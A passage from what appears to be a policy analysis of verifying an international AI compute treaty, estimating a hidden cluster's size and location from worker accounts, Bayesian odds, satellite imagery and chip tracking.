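If all 300 racks the freight workers described reached this site and none were network cabinets, the site has at least 54,000 H100-equivalents, at 180 per Blackwell rack. The power and cooling figures give an idea of how many more it could have.

| Type of rack | 300 racks alone | From 69 MW of cooling | From 79 MW of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (64 per rack, as at Colossus) | 19,000 | 53,000 | 61,000 |
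| Blackwell | 54,000 | 96,000 | 110,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 191,000 | 140,000–190,000 | 160,000–220,000 |

Once the installer identifies the racks as Blackwell, the estimate narrows to roughly 96,000 to 110,000 H100-equivalents, or about 530 to 610 racks. The freight workers saw only about half of the racks the site was built for, so the verifier should look for another haulier or a second delivery period.

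This range is the number of chips the site could run, but the hall might hold only the 54,000 that the freight workers can account for. The real uncertainty is wider than the range, because both ends assume the same power per chip. At the higher power per chip that Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply, the range would be 80,000 to 92,000.

Without the installer's account, the estimate runs from 53,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of about four. A verifier who assumed that the freight count was complete would probably conclude that the site held 191,000, almost twice the right figure. This is because 300 Vera Rubin racks would need 69 to 94 MW, which matches the cooling and power figures well, whereas 300 Blackwell racks would leave 30 MW of cooling unexplained. A Vera Rubin rack weighs perhaps 0.4 tonnes more than a Blackwell one, so freight workers who remember the crate weights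 on the paperwork could help the verifier avoid this mistake and partly make up for the missing installer.

### Where it is

The utility engineer knows the address, which the verifier can compare with the gate a driver remembers. With only the pipefitter's account, the verifier might have much less to go on. Suppose a bus with covered windows took 40 minutes to carry the pipefitter from a known town to the site. At 30 to 60 km an hour, the site would be 20 to 40 km away by road, inside a ring of about 3,800 square kilometres around the town.

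Even that would greatly reduce the area to search. Commercial satellite pictures start at about $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that price, photographing the whole ring once would cost $57,000, while photographing all of China once would cost $144 million. Governments have their own satellites, but their analysts have limited time, so a smaller search area would help them too. Because roads bend, the site may be closer to the town than the ring suggests, and the search should also cover the area inside the ring.

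### How likely it is that the cluster exists

An estimate of 100,000 H100-equivalents is no use if the site is really something else. The verifier can combine the evidence for a hidden cluster by multiplying odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio of each account

Suppose a country has 25 large power users whose consumption nobody can explain, and the verifier thinks there is an even chance that one of them is a hidden cluster. Each user then starts with a chance of 1 in 50, or odds of roughly 1 to 50. Suppose the utility engineer's account multiplies those odds by 10, the freight workers' by 5 and the pipefitter's by 4, before anyone has found the installer. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often such accounts turn out to be true.

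| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Chance of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent accounts | 10 × 5 × 4 / 50 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Utility and cooling accounts share one source, counted once as 10 | 10 × 5 / 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent accounts, starting odds of 1 to 500 | 10 × 5 × 4 / 500 | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| Three independent accounts and an installer's account worth 20 | 10 × 5 × 4 × 20 / 50 | 80 to 1 | 99% |

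A conversation over dinner between the pipefitter and an electrician could therefore lower the estimate from 80% to 50%. Counting their two accounts as one may be too harsh if the pipefitter also saw the chillers in person. If the pipefitter's account still multiplied the odds by 1.5, they would be 3 to 2, or 60%.

The starting odds that a site hides a cluster matter as much as any witness's account. A verifier who searches more of the country will find more buildings that look suspicious by chance, so each one should start with lower odds. Two analysts who agree about every witness may still disagree about a site because they have different estimates of how common hidden clusters are. If they write their numbers down, they can see where they differ.

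### Accounts that fit a lawful data center

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require a data center without AI chips to be on the register. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a large computing hall missing from the register could still be legal. Much of what workers see there would look the same as in a hidden cluster.

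Suppose the verifier has 100 suspicious sites and expects two to be hidden clusters, 18 to be ordinary data centers and 80 to be factories and other buildings. A chiller technician at one of the sites says that it gives off as much heat in winter as in summer. That fits all 20 computing sites and, say, one in ten of the others. This leaves two hidden clusters, 18 ordinary data centers and eight other buildings, so the chance that the site is a hidden cluster rises from 2% to 7%. The technician's account is about four times as likely if the site is a hidden cluster as if it is not.

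A second technician who reports the same thing about the same site raises the chance only to 9.6%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, even if the two have never met. However many technicians agree, the chance can't exceed 10%, because their evidence can't distinguish the two hidden clusters from the 18 ordinary data centers. The verifier needs a witness who can tell them apart, such as an installer who saw the accelerators. So the verifier can multiply the likelihood ratios of 10, 5 and 4 only if the witnesses haven't spoken to each other and their accounts rule out different innocent explanations.

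### Planted stories and rumours

There are other reasons for false reports besides rewards and the inspection quota. A state might plant a story to get a look inside a competitor's factory, and an exile group might invent one to damage a government.

The likelihood ratio can account for this risk. Suppose a hidden cluster has a 10% chance of producing a detailed report in a given year, and an innocent site has a 1% chance of producing a false one. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If a large reward raised the chance of a real report to 20% and of a false one to 5%, the verifier would hear about more real clusters, but the ratio for each report would fall to 4.

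Physical checks catch careless lies, because a false account has to make the racks, power, cooling and dates agree. They are less useful against a government whose engineers can do the same calculations to make a false account consistent. Honest witnesses usually disagree a little, as the freight workers and pipefitter do in the hypothetical case. Four strangers who all report exactly 72 MW may have been given the same script. The verifier can ask several workers about dull details that a script might leave out, such as which door the crew used or what went wrong during testing, and compare their answers. A real worker may have forgotten these details, so a poor answer should lower confidence only slightly.

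Rumours are less deliberate but can be just as misleading, as they were at the Greenbrier. If 20 people in a town heard about a secret AI center from one electrician, their reports count as one account at most, and the electrician is the person to interview.

### Whether to ask for an inspection

Each request uses one of the 20 challenge inspections that the draft treaty allows in a country each year. One way to rank the candidates is to multiply the chance that a cluster exists by its size. A site with an 80% chance of holding 100,000 H100-equivalents scores 80,000, while one with a 50% chance of holding 5,000 scores 2,500.

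Cheaper checks should come first unless the state seems about to move the hardware. A verifier whose estimate is at even odds could order a satellite picture of the address and look for the 48 chillers. Finding them would support the pipefitter's account but would not show whether the servers inside are accelerators, so the verifier would still want an installer's account or an inspection.

However, inspectors who arrived a month after the request might find an empty hall. By the earlier estimate, six riggers could unload 560 racks in 19 working days, and they could presumably remove them about as fast. The chillers, transformers and hundreds of capped coolant pipes would be much harder to remove in that time, so inspectors should bring a list of what each witness said they would find, including the fixed equipment.

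### What satellite pictures can correct

Official statements need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite pictures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. The site was to have 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total, slightly more than the Blackwell version of the reference cluster needs. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a picture taken the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site.

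Khazna's later claim that the "steel structures" were complete, made on April 21, 2025, did not hold up. A picture taken 18 days before the claim showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company also changed its target from operating by the third quarter of 2025 to finishing an initial phase in December 2026.

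The satellite pictures were useful because the analyst knew where to look. A picture from May 2024, before the announcement, showed only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, with nothing to indicate a data center. The study concludes that satellite pictures are better for following construction than for finding data centers from scratch.

A count from an aeroplane at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis found more than twice as many gas turbines as xAI had sought permits for. By October 2025, after regulators had approved 15 permanent turbines, a satellite picture showed 12. A hostile state could turn away an aeroplane but could not easily prevent a count from satellite pictures.

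The Memphis study also tested how well an analyst can judge a substation's capacity from above. The local utility had published a plan showing one new substation with a capacity of 150 MW. Another looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply 150 MW. The utility later confirmed this and said the first substation was delivering 142 MW. The correct estimate relied on a published figure for a similar substation nearby. An estimate for the whole site based on its cooling equipment gave a much wider range, from 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. At a secret site, a utility engineer who had read the nameplates would give a more precise figure than either method.

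### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite. They cannot rule out that a state could actively conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. That puts the reference cluster at the upper edge of what a state might hide.

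The evidence for the lower threshold is thin. It comes from a single open study, in which the image classifier missed all four data centers below 10 MW. The largest of the four was only 3.2 MW, so the study provides little evidence of where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, that intelligence agencies may have better methods, and that research on active concealment is lacking.

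The threshold reflects the size of the cooling plant, which is tied to electrical power. Ten megawatts of servers is close to 10,000 H100s, but could be 14,000 H100-equivalents in Blackwell racks or 20,000 to 28,000 in Vera Rubin racks. As chips improve, a state can fit more computing power into a building that satellites tend to miss.

Combining methods should help. Wasil and colleagues compare it to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If satellites missed a site 50% of the time, power monitoring 60% and worker reports 70%, all three would miss it 21% of the time, assuming their failures were independent.

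A capable state would try to make the three methods fail together. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could put the data center inside a power plant, which would hide its electricity use and give the building a believable purpose. If that raised the first two failure rates to 90% each, all three methods would miss the site 57% of the time. Worker reports would then matter more, because the plant's electricians would see cables running to a building that generated no power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, but combining those methods would be worthwhile only if they failed for different reasons.

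### Splitting the cluster

A state could avoid building one large site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new training methods need less communication between machines, which makes a training run easier to spread over several clusters and harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. They reason that a state could easily afford this split even if it made training 30% more expensive.

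| Evidence | One site of 100,000 H100s | Each of 20 sites of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | Up to 240 truckloads | Up to 12 truckloads |
| IT load | 130 MW, usually with a new substation | 6.5 MW, which many factories already have |
| Chillers of 1.8 MW, one in five spare | About 90 | About 5 |
| Repairs at 9% a year | 750 a month | About 38 a month |
| Installers | One crew may see the whole cluster | A crew may see 5% of it |
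| Satellite pictures | Large cooling plant | Below the 10 MW threshold |

Splitting a cluster across sites weakens the power and cooling evidence most, because 6.5 MW and five chillers would suit a hospital or a small factory. It weakens the freight evidence less if one warehouse serves all the sites, since the warehouse staff could count the whole shipment. The installer becomes the most valuable witness at each site, because the accelerators are the only thing there that looks unusual.

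The state also has to hide 20 sites instead of one. If each had a 10% chance of being found, independently of the others, the verifier would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Any one of them would violate the draft treaty, but a verifier that found only one would know about just a twentieth of the cluster.

Specialists who travel between sites could help estimate the rest. Suppose one field engineer lists eight sites, another lists ten, and four appear on both lists. The method used earlier for serial numbers gives an estimate of 8 × 10 / 4, or 20 sites in total. If each engineer covers a separate region, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

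The most extreme version would keep every site below the legal limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, found that the treaty's definition of a covered cluster made such a network illegal but hard to catch, because someone caught with one node (a small group of chips) could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to its simulations, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many nodes.

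MIRI argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could guarantee all the technicians would stay silent. MIRI is right about the guarantee, but the number of technicians may be modest. If one technician set up two nodes a day, 30,000 nodes would take 15,000 person-days, or 150 people working for 100 days, and a state could vet that many people. But each of them would have installed about 200 nodes and would have good reason to suspect that the nodes belonged together, whereas a landlord or electrician who saw only one node would have seen nothing illegal.

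### Tracking chips instead of sites

Split clusters are one reason Scher and Thiergart give for a verifier to concentrate on chips instead of hunting for secret data centers. They argue that a state that already has the chips could probably hide each group of 5,000, because the cooling equipment may look ordinary and 6 MW is about what 5,500 American homes use. They also point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, so a large state has power sources no utility engineer would see.

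They add that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. Inspecting every medium-sized data center would mean visiting hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run a government's classified networks, and most would contain no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips. They conclude that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centers, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

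Tracking does little about chips that left the factory before it began, and the smuggling estimates suggest how many of those there could be. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification as violations require less computing. But they warn that if the search fails, monitoring under an agreement would cover only the chips that states choose to show.

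Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that, under an agreement like Plan A, a state hiding 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. If that is right, a worker who comes forward three years after construction could still help verifiers.

Chip records and workers' accounts are most useful together, because sales records can show how many chips are missing and workers can say where some of them went. Suppose the records show that 45,000 Blackwell chips, or 112,500 H100-equivalents, are missing. The site in the invented case, with room for 96,000 to 110,000 H100-equivalents, could account for nearly all of them. If 250,000 Blackwell chips were missing, or 625,000 H100-equivalents, the same site would explain only about a sixth, and the verifier would have to keep looking for the rest.
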